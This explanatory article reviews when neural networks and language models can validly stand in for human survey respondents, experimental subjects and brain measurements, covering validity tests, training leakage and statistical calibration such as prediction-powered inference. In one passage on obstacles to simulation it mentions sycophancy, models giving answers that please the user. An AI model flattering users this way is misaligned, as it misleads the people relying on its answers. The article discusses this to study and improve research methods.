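# Neural networks as stand-ins for human subjects, and when the substitution is valid

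## What it means to put a neural network in a person's place

Psychologists, pollsters and neuroscientists study people by giving them questions, pictures or sentences and recording their responses. Many now give the same material to artificial neural networks and treat the output as information about people. These networks are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting millions or billions of adjustable numbers to examples. A network used in place of people is a stand-in, and the people the conclusion is about, such as American voters or adults with normal eyesight, are its target population.

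The best-known case comes from polling. After each US presidential election, the American National Election Study asks several thousand people how they voted. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) turned details these respondents had given, such as race, age, party, ideology and church attendance, into short first-person descriptions ending in "I voted for". GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, then completed the sentence. Such a description is called a persona prompt, and a model answering as the described person is called a simulated respondent.

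*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which people saw one picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. When the central picture showed a deer, one participant chose a dog and a horse-drawn cart, but not a canoe. A vision model that did not take the deer into account paired the cart with the canoe, because both are vehicles, and left out the dog.

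In neuroscience, the response to be predicted is a measurement of brain activity. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) had five people read 1,000 six-word sentences, such as "A king must have an heir", during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The researchers put the same sentences through GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI language model, and fitted an encoding model, a rule that turns GPT2-XL's internal activity into a predicted response of the brain's language areas. The encoding model can then predict the response to any new sentence without a scanner.

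The earliest work was on vision and the brain. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects also predict how neurons respond in the higher visual areas of monkeys, and many laboratories adopted such networks as models of the visual system. *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2016) compared image networks with human similarity judgements. The networks accounted for much of the variation in these judgements but missed distinctions that matter to people until the researchers adjusted them. Researchers turned to language models once the models could write fluently. In 2022 Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon sampling" for building a virtual sample from persona prompts. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) proposed *Homo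 silicus* as a companion to *Homo economicus*, the idealised rational agent of economic theory.

### How the outputs come about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Training adjusts the model's parameters until it gives high probability to the tokens that do come next in a very large body of text. The probabilities depend on context. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is a likely next word after "Can you come" and "bananas" is unlikely, while "Can you eat" reverses the two. A persona prompt uses this effect. A description of a churchgoing conservative makes "Trump" a likelier next word than a description of a liberal student does. To produce text, a program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context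 and repeats.

The original GPT-3 only continued text. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions with good replies and on human ratings of its output. Researchers can then tell the model what to do. *FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of US presidential elections, used the instruction "Assume the role of a U.S. citizen".

This further training distorts sampling because the probabilities now reflect which reply raters would favour as well as how often people write one thing or another. In an experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), researchers asked an assistant model the same two-option question 200 times and got the same answer every time. When they asked it how answers would divide, it gave 70 to 30, which was the correct shape. Anyone who counted the 200 calls as 200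 people would have reported unanimity.

How a researcher extracts an answer from the model affects the result. They can read off the probabilities of the first token, force a choice from a fixed list, or ask for a percentage for each option. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such methods on ten models and four political surveys, using 32 million simulated responses. Forcing a choice from a list best matched individual respondents on most of the surveys, while asking for percentages best matched the distribution of answers within groups. The best method therefore depends on whether the goal is to match individuals or groups, even before the quality of the model is considered.

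A vision model turns each picture into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the models that Born and colleagues used. To compare two pictures, the computer multiplies their lists number by number and adds up the products. Given three pictures, it treats the pair with the highest total as the most alike and the remaining picture as the odd one out. Most vision models learn from labels, captions or the images alone, so researchers often add a step that reweights the numbers to fit human judgements. Born and colleagues let the context picture change the weights. For example, a deer raises the weight of whatever the dog and the horse have in common. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. For one widely used model, already adjusted to human judgements, reweighting without context left accuracy at 60 percent on new trials, and reweighting with context raised it to 69 percent.

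Tuckute and colleagues' encoding model uses regression. A given layer of GPT2-XL produces 1,600 numbers for each sentence, and the regression fits a weight to each number so that the weighted sum comes close to the measured brain response. Because there were more weights than sentences, an unrestricted fit would have reproduced the noise in the data along with the signal. The researchers therefore used ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and scored the result on sentences they had kept out of the fit. GPT2-XL was never given brain data. Newer systems replace the weighted sum with another neural network. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, TRIBE v2, built at Meta, which predicts responses to video, sound and text. The team trained and tested it on more than 1,000 hours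 of scans from 720 people.

### What a stand-in can get right or wrong

A stand-in can be accurate about one thing and inaccurate about another. In an invented example, four people rate their support for a new tax from 0 to 10, then rate it again after reading an argument in its favour. Researchers use three stand-ins to reproduce the ratings.

| | Real people | Stand-in A | Stand-in B | Stand-in C |
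|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Dan | 7 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Variance | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Correlation with real answers | | undefined | 1 | −1 |
| Average after the argument | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Treatment effect | +1 | +3 | +1 | +1 |

Variance measures how spread out answers are. It is the average squared distance of the answers from their average, which for the real people is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. Correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two lists rise and fall together. A constant gap between the lists does not affect it. The treatment effect is the difference in average outcome between people who receive a treatment, here the argument, and people who do not. In most real experiments, each person is randomly assigned to only one of the two conditions.

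Stand-in A gets only the average right. It gives everyone the same answer and triples the effect of the argument. Stand-in B is two points too high for every person, but it ranks them correctly and gets the treatment effect exactly right, because a constant error cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. Stand-in C matches the average, the spread and the effect, but is wrong about all four people. A pollster could use C but not B. A campaign testing its message could use either B or C. A researcher studying polarisation couldn't use A, because it gives everyone the same answer.

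Real stand-ins fail in these ways too. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* describes a case study on a US dietary survey in which the estimated average energy intake came within 5 percent of the true one. But women in their late sixties with the same weight range, ethnicity and diet ate very different amounts, and the models could not tell them apart. Uniform answers like Stand-in A's also occur in real studies. When Horton and colleagues collected 100 simulated opinions on a price rise for each of several political outlooks, about half of the sets contained a single answer repeated 100 times. When simulated answers vary less than real people's do, this is called variance compression.

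The table has no row for the mental process that produces an answer, which is often what a psychologist or neuroscientist most wants to learn about. Matching answers are weak evidence that a model shares that process. A vision model that gives every picture a fixed position will agree with people as long as context makes no difference, but disagree with them when a deer appears. A language model may reproduce a famous experimental result because the published result was in its training data, a problem known as training leakage. Researchers guard against leakage with out-of-sample tests, which use data the model could not have seen. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), for example, used the 2024 votes of 5,521 Americans because the model's knowledge ended in June of that year. Passing such a test rules out recall of the result, but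 does not establish whether the model and the voter reached the answer in a similar way.

### How high a score is possible

People do not always give the same answer twice, and no stand-in can be expected to predict a person's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do. A stand-in's accuracy can therefore be divided by test-retest consistency, the rate at which people repeat their answers when asked again later. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers after two weeks and a stand-in matches 60 percent, its normalised score is 60/80, or 0.75. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes this way of scoring digital twins, which are simulated respondents built from rich data about one real individual. Researchers should report the raw score too, because a stand-in that matches 45 percent of answers when people repeat 60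 percent also scores 0.75.

Brain researchers compare a model's score with the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the random variation in the data. Tuckute and colleagues estimated a ceiling of r = 0.56 for the language areas, and their encoding model reached r = 0.38, about two thirds of the ceiling. The result looks weaker when the correlations are squared to give the share of variance explained, because the model then accounts for 14 percent out of an attainable 31 percent, less than half.

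A model can score above a noise ceiling. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, estimated one by comparing each participant's choice with the majority choice of the others. On broad distinctions between kinds of object, people agreed with the majority 62 percent of the time, while vision models that the researchers had adjusted to human judgements scored 66 to 69 percent. Similarly, TRIBE v2's predictions of brain activity track a group's average response more closely than most members' own scans do, and about twice as closely as the typical member's in the cleanest dataset. In both cases the target is the typical response, and one person's response contains individual differences and measurement noise that a prediction of the average does not. Predicting a particular person's brain activity is harder, and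 d'Ascoli and colleagues had to retrain the model on up to an hour of each person's scans to improve those predictions.

### Piloting, adding and replacing

How much evidence a stand-in needs depends on what its user does next, and piloting needs the least. To use one of Gligorić's examples, a survey designer might try "How often do you eat fruit?" and "Yesterday, did you eat any fruit?" on simulated respondents, then send the clearer version to real ones. Horton and colleagues call piloting the most obvious use of their agents, and d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest it for brain scans. If the pilot misleads, the human study that follows will usually expose the mistake. But if an idea looks hopeless in simulation, the human study may never be run.

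A researcher can also add model answers to human ones. In statistical calibration, the model and a small human sample answer the same questions, and the researcher uses the gap between their answers to estimate the model's bias and correct a much larger set of model answers. This works even if the model is biased, provided the human sample represents the target population well enough to estimate that bias. The gain can be modest. In Gligorić's dietary example, adding 10,000 simulated respondents to 100 people increased the effective sample size by about 15 percent, roughly the same as adding 15 more people.

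When a model replaces people altogether, researchers have no human data to check its results against. They usually show that the model matched human results in one setting and then rely on it in a related one. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a match, however good, cannot rule out systematic error in the new setting, and they consider the approach unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis. Evidence that a model can replace people must therefore concern the same target, population and type of question as the conclusion.

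Readers also need to know when a model has replaced people. Futurism's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* recounts how the news site Axios quoted findings from a company called Aaru as the views of American adults, then later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. Since June 2026, *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has defined respondents as human beings and reserved the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from them. AAPOR members may still combine human and AI-generated answers, but they must say so and explain how they produced the generated ones.

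## Reasoning from a stand-in to people

Medical researchers used substitutes for people long before neural networks existed. They test drugs and poisons on animals first because early tests on people could do serious harm. In *Animal Models of Human Disease*, Green asks how studying other species can teach us about human illness. This is difficult partly because similar symptoms can have different causes. *Lost in Translation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that 150 clinical trials of drugs developed in mice against sepsis, a runaway immune response to infection, failed to help patients. Mice and people appear to respond alike to burns and acute infections, but research published in 2013 found that the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

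### Three tests from animal research

In 1984 the psychologist Paul Willner proposed judging animal models of depression by their face, predictive and construct validity. Researchers now apply these tests to models of many illnesses, and can also apply them to a simulated respondent.

Face validity is outward resemblance. A rat that loses interest in sugar water, for example, somewhat resembles a patient who no longer enjoys anything. A simulated respondent has face validity if its answers read like a person's. Several of the studies that Hullman and colleagues review asked human raters whether they could tell the two apart. Fluent writing makes this test easy to pass. In *AI Surrogacy in Psychological Research*, D'Alessandro and Thompson note that readers often find language-model text more humanlike than text by real people, in fields from poetry to talk therapy.

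An animal model has predictive validity if treatments that help patients also change the animal's behaviour and treatments that don't help patients leave it unchanged. The second condition is needed because a test that approved every drug would meet the first. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But the models also showed statistically significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. Variance compression makes such false positives more likely, because small differences reach statistical significance more easily when answers hardly vary.

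Construct validity concerns what underlies the behaviour. An animal model has it if the animal shares the process thought to cause the illness, and a questionnaire has it if the questions measure the intended trait. Psychologists check a questionnaire by testing whether its scores relate to other traits as expected. In D'Alessandro and Thompson's example, scores for social anxiety should rise with general anxiety and fall with social confidence. They also describe a test of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on six areas of moral judgement. People's judgements about purity and loyalty rose and fell together, while the model's moved in opposite directions. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, found a similar weakness in studies of personality. Language models reproduced the broad patterns but were less accurate on individual questions,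 and they exaggerated the correlations between traits.

### The extrapolator's circle

All three tests require data from people, but the method is meant to save researchers from collecting such data. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Scientists study a model because they cannot study the target well enough directly. To trust the model, they must know that it resembles the target in the respects that matter. But if they have to measure the effect in the target to find this out, they no longer need the model.

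One response is to assume that results carry over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where scientists know least. The objection is especially strong for simulated respondents, because some researchers hope to use them to stand in for elites, small minorities and people of the past, whose answers are scarce or impossible to collect.

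Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing, in which scientists compare the model and the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, which cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but an experiment to establish the cause would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same type of mutation as cells in living rats. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole path from exposure to tumour in a person.

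This method is hard to apply to a language model. A rat's liver and a human liver do the same job and have a common evolutionary origin, but researchers have not agreed on any part of a language model that corresponds to a person remembering what they ate yesterday. They can read every number inside an open model without knowing what most of them do. When they do work out a model's method, it can be very different from a person's. Anthis and colleagues cite a small network that uses Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2.

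In Steel's account, scientists need to compare only a late stage of a process if any important earlier difference would show up there. For a language model, late stages include its pattern of errors and the correlations between its answers. A mismatch there is good evidence of a difference, as with GPT-3.5's moral judgements. A match is weaker evidence than it was for the rat, because developers train language models to reproduce human text, whereas nobody bred rats to show human-like mutations. A model's text can therefore match even when everything behind it differs. Statistical calibration can partly avoid this problem, under conditions that a later section sets out.

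### From matching outputs to shared mechanisms

Neuroscientists have often gone further and inferred from a match that a network works as the brain does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that this is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street does not prove that it rained, because a pipe may have burst. Similarly, if a model does what people do, its outputs will correlate with human data, but the correlation does not prove that it does. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both show the right time, but opening one does not show how the other works.

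They add that researchers apply the faulty rule only when it suits them. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to see can make a network label a panda a gibbon. If a match with human data implied human-like processing, such an error would show that the network had never matched people. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs better training.

Most scientific reasoning is inductive, however, and a match can make a shared mechanism more probable without proving it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

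odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the mechanism is shared) / P(match if it is not)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a network and people share a mechanism, and expects a match 90 percent of the time if they do. If different mechanisms would also produce a match 60 percent of the time, observing one raises the chance of a shared mechanism only to 27 percent. If they would do so 5 percent of the time, it raises the chance to 82 percent. The strength of the inference therefore depends on how unlikely a match would be if the mechanisms differed.

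Many uses of networks require no claim about mechanisms. Cichy and Kaiser (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks as Scientific Models*, argue that networks can predict and help explain human abilities, and that scientists overlook the value of networks for exploration. D'Alessandro and Thompson describe an example in which researchers train networks to imitate people playing a game about cooperation, then use a second program to search for rules that make the networks cooperate more. New human players then try the rules. The networks have served their purpose if some of the rules increase cooperation among these players, regardless of how the networks chose their moves.

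Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, defend the stronger claim that some networks do share mechanisms with the brain. They use the case described earlier, in which networks trained only to recognise objects also predicted neural activity in the visual system. They argue that this would be a near-miracle if the networks shared nothing important with the brain. Several alternatives predicted the activity less well: untrained networks, layers matched to the wrong brain area, recordings from other brain areas, and idealised models given perfect knowledge of each object's category. In terms of Bayes' rule, these weaker predictions suggest that a match would be improbable without shared mechanisms.

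Cao and Yamins explain the match by what they call the contravariance principle. They define task A as harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. The systems that can do A are then a subset of those that can do B, so harder tasks leave fewer possible solutions. Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Two systems that can both sort the photographs are therefore more likely to be alike. They admit that the principle can fail. Evolution may have arrived at one of several good solutions by accident, or the task may have been too easy to rule out the alternatives.

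Yamins and Nayebi proved a version of the principle in *Contravariance Theory* (August 2026). They consider two networks whose activity at two neighbouring layers matches after a linear transformation, which may mix many units together. Hard tasks then force individual units to match as well. The share of units in the earlier layer with an exact counterpart in the other network is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of units the task requires. If a task requires 900 units, the theorem guarantees a 90 percent match in a layer of 1,000 but only 9 percent in a layer of 10,000. The guarantee is therefore strongest for networks barely large enough for their task. The theorem is about pairs of artificial networks, so applying it to the brain means assuming that the brain resembles one in the relevant ways.

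The principle offers little support for using simulated respondents. Choosing one of five answers to a survey question is an easy task in Cao and Yamins's sense, and a lookup table of past polls by age and party could often predict the answer. Writing fluent text on any subject is much harder, but people did not evolve to predict the next word of a web page, so the model and the brain may not be solving the same problem.

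Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that whether a model improves understanding depends on evidence connecting it to the thing it represents. She calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. A researcher could know every step in a program that simulates voters and still have no reason to think that voters follow those steps. An opaque model can improve understanding if independent studies support the connections it relies on. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, summarises Sullivan's view as being that, until such evidence exists, the model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how something could come about. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* replies that opacity is itself a problem, because the lack of a theory of why deep networks predict as well as they do limits what scientists can learn from them about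 the world. This gap matters most in new settings, because a researcher who doesn't know why a model works cannot tell when it will stop working.

### Which people the training data describe

For a simulated respondent, much of the link to people comes from the training data. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, Crockett and Messeri question the hope that such models will let researchers study more diverse populations. Psychology already relies heavily on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and on tasks removed from everyday life. They argue that AI surrogates entrench both habits while giving researchers the illusion that their findings apply more widely. A persona prompt can name any nationality, but it adds no information about people who are barely represented in the training data. Researchers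 often have the fewest human answers to check against for these same people, which makes the extrapolator's circle hardest to escape in their case.

Anthis and colleagues cite several studies that support the worry about whose opinions models reflect. In these studies, models overrepresented the opinions of wealthy, young and liberal people in WEIRD countries. *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability* calls the critique "correct but incomplete", because language models can also make research with diverse human participants easier.

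Anthis and colleagues are more optimistic about simulation itself. They name five obstacles, all of which they consider tractable. One is lack of diversity. In one game, each player asks for 11 to 20 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Models nearly always asked for 19 or 20, while people's requests varied widely around a median of 17. Another obstacle is bias, which they define as inaccuracy about particular groups. By this definition, removing a stereotype can make a simulation worse. About 90 percent of chief executives at the largest US companies are men, so a model trained to portray equal numbers of men and women would be inaccurate. A third is sycophancy, the tendency to give answers that please the user. Suggested remedies include putting long interviews with real people into the prompt and asking the model to predict answers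 as an expert would instead of playing a role.

Researchers can test these remedies wherever human data exist. The other two obstacles are harder. Anthis and colleagues call them alienness, meaning human-like answers from non-human processes, and generalization to new populations and settings. These are the earlier problems of mechanism and the extrapolator's circle. Anthis says in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) that solving them may require a general theory of how language models work. For now, he and his colleagues recommend simulation for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false ones.

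### What each kind of conclusion requires

Prediction requires the least evidence. The network only needs to pass an out-of-sample test on the same population and a similar type of question, even if its mechanism is entirely different from people's. It is difficult to judge how similar the new question must be. Luke Hewitt, who has tested language models against past experiments, told Miller that in most cases researchers cannot yet be confident that a new use is close enough to those already tested.

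A stand-in can support a conclusion about a treatment effect only if it responds to the treatment as people do, which includes not responding when the treatment has no effect on people. The researcher also needs to know what the effect depends on. In an example from Reiss (2017), a difference in digestive systems matters when scientists apply a finding about a poison in one species to another, because digestion affects whether the poison does harm.

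Large interventions create a further problem because they can change the conditions that produced the earlier data. Steel cites an irrigation scheme in a Malaysian village that allowed two rice harvests a year. Incomes rose at first, even for labourers with little land. Then landowners found that rented harvesting machines suited the faster schedule better than hired workers, and the labourers lost wages. A model fitted to village life before the scheme could have predicted the early gains but missed the later losses.

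A claim about mechanism requires evidence about the process as well as the result. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) sets out a standard from the philosophy of science that a model explains a phenomenon only if its parts and their interactions correspond to those of the real system. Cao and Yamins accept a fairly abstract correspondence, such as one between a network's layers and brain areas. Under either standard, a mechanism found inside a network is only a hypothesis about people. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating it as one and testing it independently. For example, if researchers found that a model judges a theft by first estimating the victim's loss, they could remove that estimate from the model's internal activity, hide the loss from human participants, and compare how the two sets of judgements change.

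## Statistical conditions for using model answers as data

A researcher who wants only a number, such as an average donation or the gap between two parties, does not need a theory of how a language model works. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, treat the model as a black box that turns text into text and derive two conditions for drawing valid conclusions from its output. The material used to test the model must not overlap with its training material, and the model's errors must leave the estimated quantity unchanged. Hullman and colleagues apply both conditions to simulated respondents.

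### No training leakage

Researchers usually estimate a model's accuracy on new questions by testing it on questions with known human answers. Training leakage, where test questions appear in the model's training data, makes this estimate too high. Suppose a model correctly predicts the results of 90 percent of the experiments in its training data and 60 percent of other experiments. A researcher who tests it on famous experiments, four fifths of which were in the training data, will measure 84 percent accuracy, but the model's accuracy on new experiments will be only 60 percent.

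Leakage distorts the result only when it is more common in the test than in the target, so researchers can address it through study design. They can use a fixed model released before the test material existed, or they can list every scenario they care about and draw the test set from that list at random. The model may have memorised part of the list, but a random sample contains roughly the same share of memorised scenarios, so accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy on the whole list, though not on scenarios outside it.

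Telling a model to ignore its training data does not reliably stop it from using that data. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress. It completed 344 of them word for word, and still completed 330 when the prompt told it to disregard everything after the bill's introduction. Hullman and colleagues note that the largest commercial models tend to imitate people best, but their developers rarely disclose the training data.

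### Errors that leave the estimate unchanged

A model can pass a fair test of accuracy and still give the wrong answer to a research question. Hullman and colleagues show this with a regression of donations on party. Let Z be 0 for supporters of party A and 1 for supporters of party B, with equal numbers of each. The slope is then the difference between the two parties' average donations. The amounts below are invented.

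| | Party A | Party B | Overall average | Slope (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real donations | $40 | $50 | $45 | $10 |
| Model answers | $38 | $52 | $45 | $14 |
| Error | −$2 | +$2 | $0 | +$4 |

The model is within 5 percent of each party's average and gets the overall average exactly right, but it overstates the gap between the parties by 40 percent. The general formula follows from the definition of a regression slope, which is Cov(Z, Y)/Var(Z) for an outcome Y. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. A model answer is the real answer plus an error, and covariances add, so:

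slope from model answers = true slope + Cov(Z, error) / Var(Z)

In the example, the average of Z times the error is ½ × 2 = 1, and the product of their averages is 0, so Cov(Z, error) is 1 − 0 = 1. Var(Z) is ½ × ½ = ¼, so the slope is off by 1 ÷ ¼ = 4 dollars.

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) points out that drawing more answers from a model reduces only the random error of the simulation. With a million simulated donors, the estimate would settle at $14, with a confidence interval far too narrow to include the true $10.

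Errors of this kind are likely when a persona prompt names the party, because any exaggeration of what the label implies adds directly to the gap between the parties. Hullman and colleagues cite research in which a model's accounts of belonging to a social group were more like outsiders' descriptions than members' own.

A model can get most individual answers right and still give biased estimates. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another would answer yes, and a model gets 90 percent of the answers right in each group. If all its errors turn a no into a yes in the first group and a yes into a no in the second, the estimates will be 70 and 30 percent, which doubles the gap. If the errors run the other way, both estimates will be 50 percent and the gap will vanish. Hullman and colleagues report a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90 percent accurate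 gave a regression estimate with a bias of roughly 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time, rather than the intended 95.

For a treatment effect, the model's errors must have the same average with and without the treatment. Perkowski, whose analysis Hullman and colleagues summarise, calls this the treatment-invariant simulation assumption. The model's answers can be too high for one person and too low for another without biasing the estimate, because errors that are the same in both conditions cancel when the researcher subtracts one condition from the other. Stand-in A in the earlier table tripled the effect of the argument because its errors changed with the treatment and so did not cancel.

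### Substituting and correcting

Hullman and colleagues describe studies that reproduced people's behaviour in trust games and then treated the model as a source of evidence about human trust in general. Checking a model in one setting can miss errors that matter in another. In the example, a researcher who compared average donations would find a perfect match, but the model's estimate of the party gap would still be wrong. Checking the gap itself brings back the extrapolator's circle, because a researcher with enough donation data from both parties to check the gap can estimate it without the model.

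Statistical calibration, by contrast, keeps the human answers in the final estimate. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It suits any problem with a few trusted measurements and many easily obtained predictions. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives examples from medical cohort studies and satellite monitoring of the environment.

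Suppose a researcher wants the average donation in a population. She asks 100 randomly chosen people, who give $43 on average. She also has a model predict what each of these 100 people would give, and the predictions average $47. Finally, she has it predict the donations of 10,000 other people from the same population, whose characteristics she knows but whom she has not asked. These predictions average $46. The PPI estimate is:

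average model answer in the large sample + (average human answer − average model answer in the small sample)

= 46 + (43 − 47) = $42

The model's predictions suggest that the 100 people were, by chance, slightly more generous than the population, so the corrected estimate is a dollar below the human average.

The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the model is. Let μ be the true average donation and m the model's average prediction over the whole population. The first term of the formula equals m on average and the bracket equals μ − m on average, so they add up to μ. If the model predicted $1,000 for everyone, the estimate would be 1,000 + (43 − 1,000) = $43, the human average. If the model produced random numbers, the estimate would still be right on average, but it would be noisier.

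This guarantee requires only part of the no-leakage condition. The model's training data may include text about similar surveys, but not the answers in the human sample. If it included those answers, the model would look more accurate on them than on the large sample, and the bracket would underestimate the model's error.

### How much precision a model adds

Whether the model is useful depends on the variance of the estimate. With n people, N model answers in the large sample, human answers Y and model answers f, it is:

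Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

The human average alone has variance Var(Y)/n. When N is large, the first term of PPI's variance is close to zero, so PPI improves on the human average only if the model's errors vary less than people's answers do. A constant error adds no variance, so stand-in B from the earlier table, which was two points too high for everyone, would be ideal, and a few people would be enough to measure its error. Stand-in A got the average right but gave everyone the same answer, so using it would not improve on the human average.

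A poor model can make the plain version of PPI less precise than the human data alone. The tuned version, PPI++, multiplies every model answer by a weight λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the researcher ignores the model, and at λ = 1 she uses the formula above. With a very large N, the variance becomes:

[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, f) + λ² Var(f)] / n

The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f), provided that value lies between 0 and 1. It then equals Var(Y)(1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for the same people. This multiplies the variance by 1 − r², so n people give the same precision as n/(1 − r²) people would without the predictions.

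| Correlation r | Variance removed | 500 people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 505 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 549 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 667 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 980 |

These figures are upper limits. With n people and a finite number N of model answers, the share of variance removed is r²/(1 + n/N), so 500 people and 500 model answers at a correlation of 0.5 give the same precision as 571 people alone. If the researcher estimates the weight λ from the same small human sample, the final estimate is no longer exactly unbiased, although the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

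The formula also limits how many people a model can replace. At a correlation of 0.5, matching the precision of 1,000 people takes more than 750 people, however many model answers the researcher adds. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula by which a study with 800 people would need 3,200 model answers to match that precision.

In an experiment, model answers make the estimated effect more precise only if they correlate with human answers within each condition, meaning they predict which people will answer higher or lower than others in the same condition. Predicting that an argument raises average support for a tax doesn't help, because calibration already takes that average from the human participants.

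### Gains in practice

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, used PPI to plan studies that combine human answers with model predictions. Given the cost of each and the expected correlation between them, a researcher can calculate the cheapest mix that reaches a chosen precision. In a test on moral dilemmas, they added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13 percent in effective sample size. By the formula for estimating an average, this gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

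*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends the design to randomised experiments in which researchers observe outcomes for some participants and have predictions for all of them. Van Loon and Kanopka derive estimators of the average treatment effect that are unbiased even in small samples, and provide software for choosing among them and dividing a budget between people and predictions. They consider it unreliable to replace people with simulated answers.

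*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration on three survey questions and found that tuning the correction was essential. One was the US dietary question described earlier, and the others concerned living standards and the Supreme Court. Two of the four methods for generating answers used prompts, and the other two fine-tuned the model, meaning that they trained it further on survey data. Without correction, the estimates were off by 35 to 86 percent, depending on the method. A crude baseline, which reused the previous day's diet or picked opinions at random, was off by only 24 percent. Tuned correction with 100 human answers reduced the error to between 3 and 5 percent for all four methods.

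The gains in precision were much smaller. The largest, on the dietary question, was equivalent to adding 14 percent more people, and no method averaged a gain of more than 7 percent. With λ fixed at 1, precision fell in every case. The worst method lost the equivalent of 43 of the 100 people on average over the three questions, and 73 on the dietary question.

The tuned weights were low, averaging between 0.05 and 0.3, so it was best to rely on these models very little. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) also tries reduced weights, because full correction can overadjust when model answers correlate only weakly with human ones.

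Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide 1,000 human answers on the dietary question between fine-tuning and correction. An answer used for fine-tuning cannot also be used for correction, because the model would look too accurate on it. Error was lowest when 200 answers went to fine-tuning and 800 to correction. Using 600 or more for fine-tuning raised the error from about 1 percent to 3 percent, while the gain in precision rose only from 0.3 to 1.2 percent. Researchers commonly use all their human answers for fine-tuning, which leaves none for correction.

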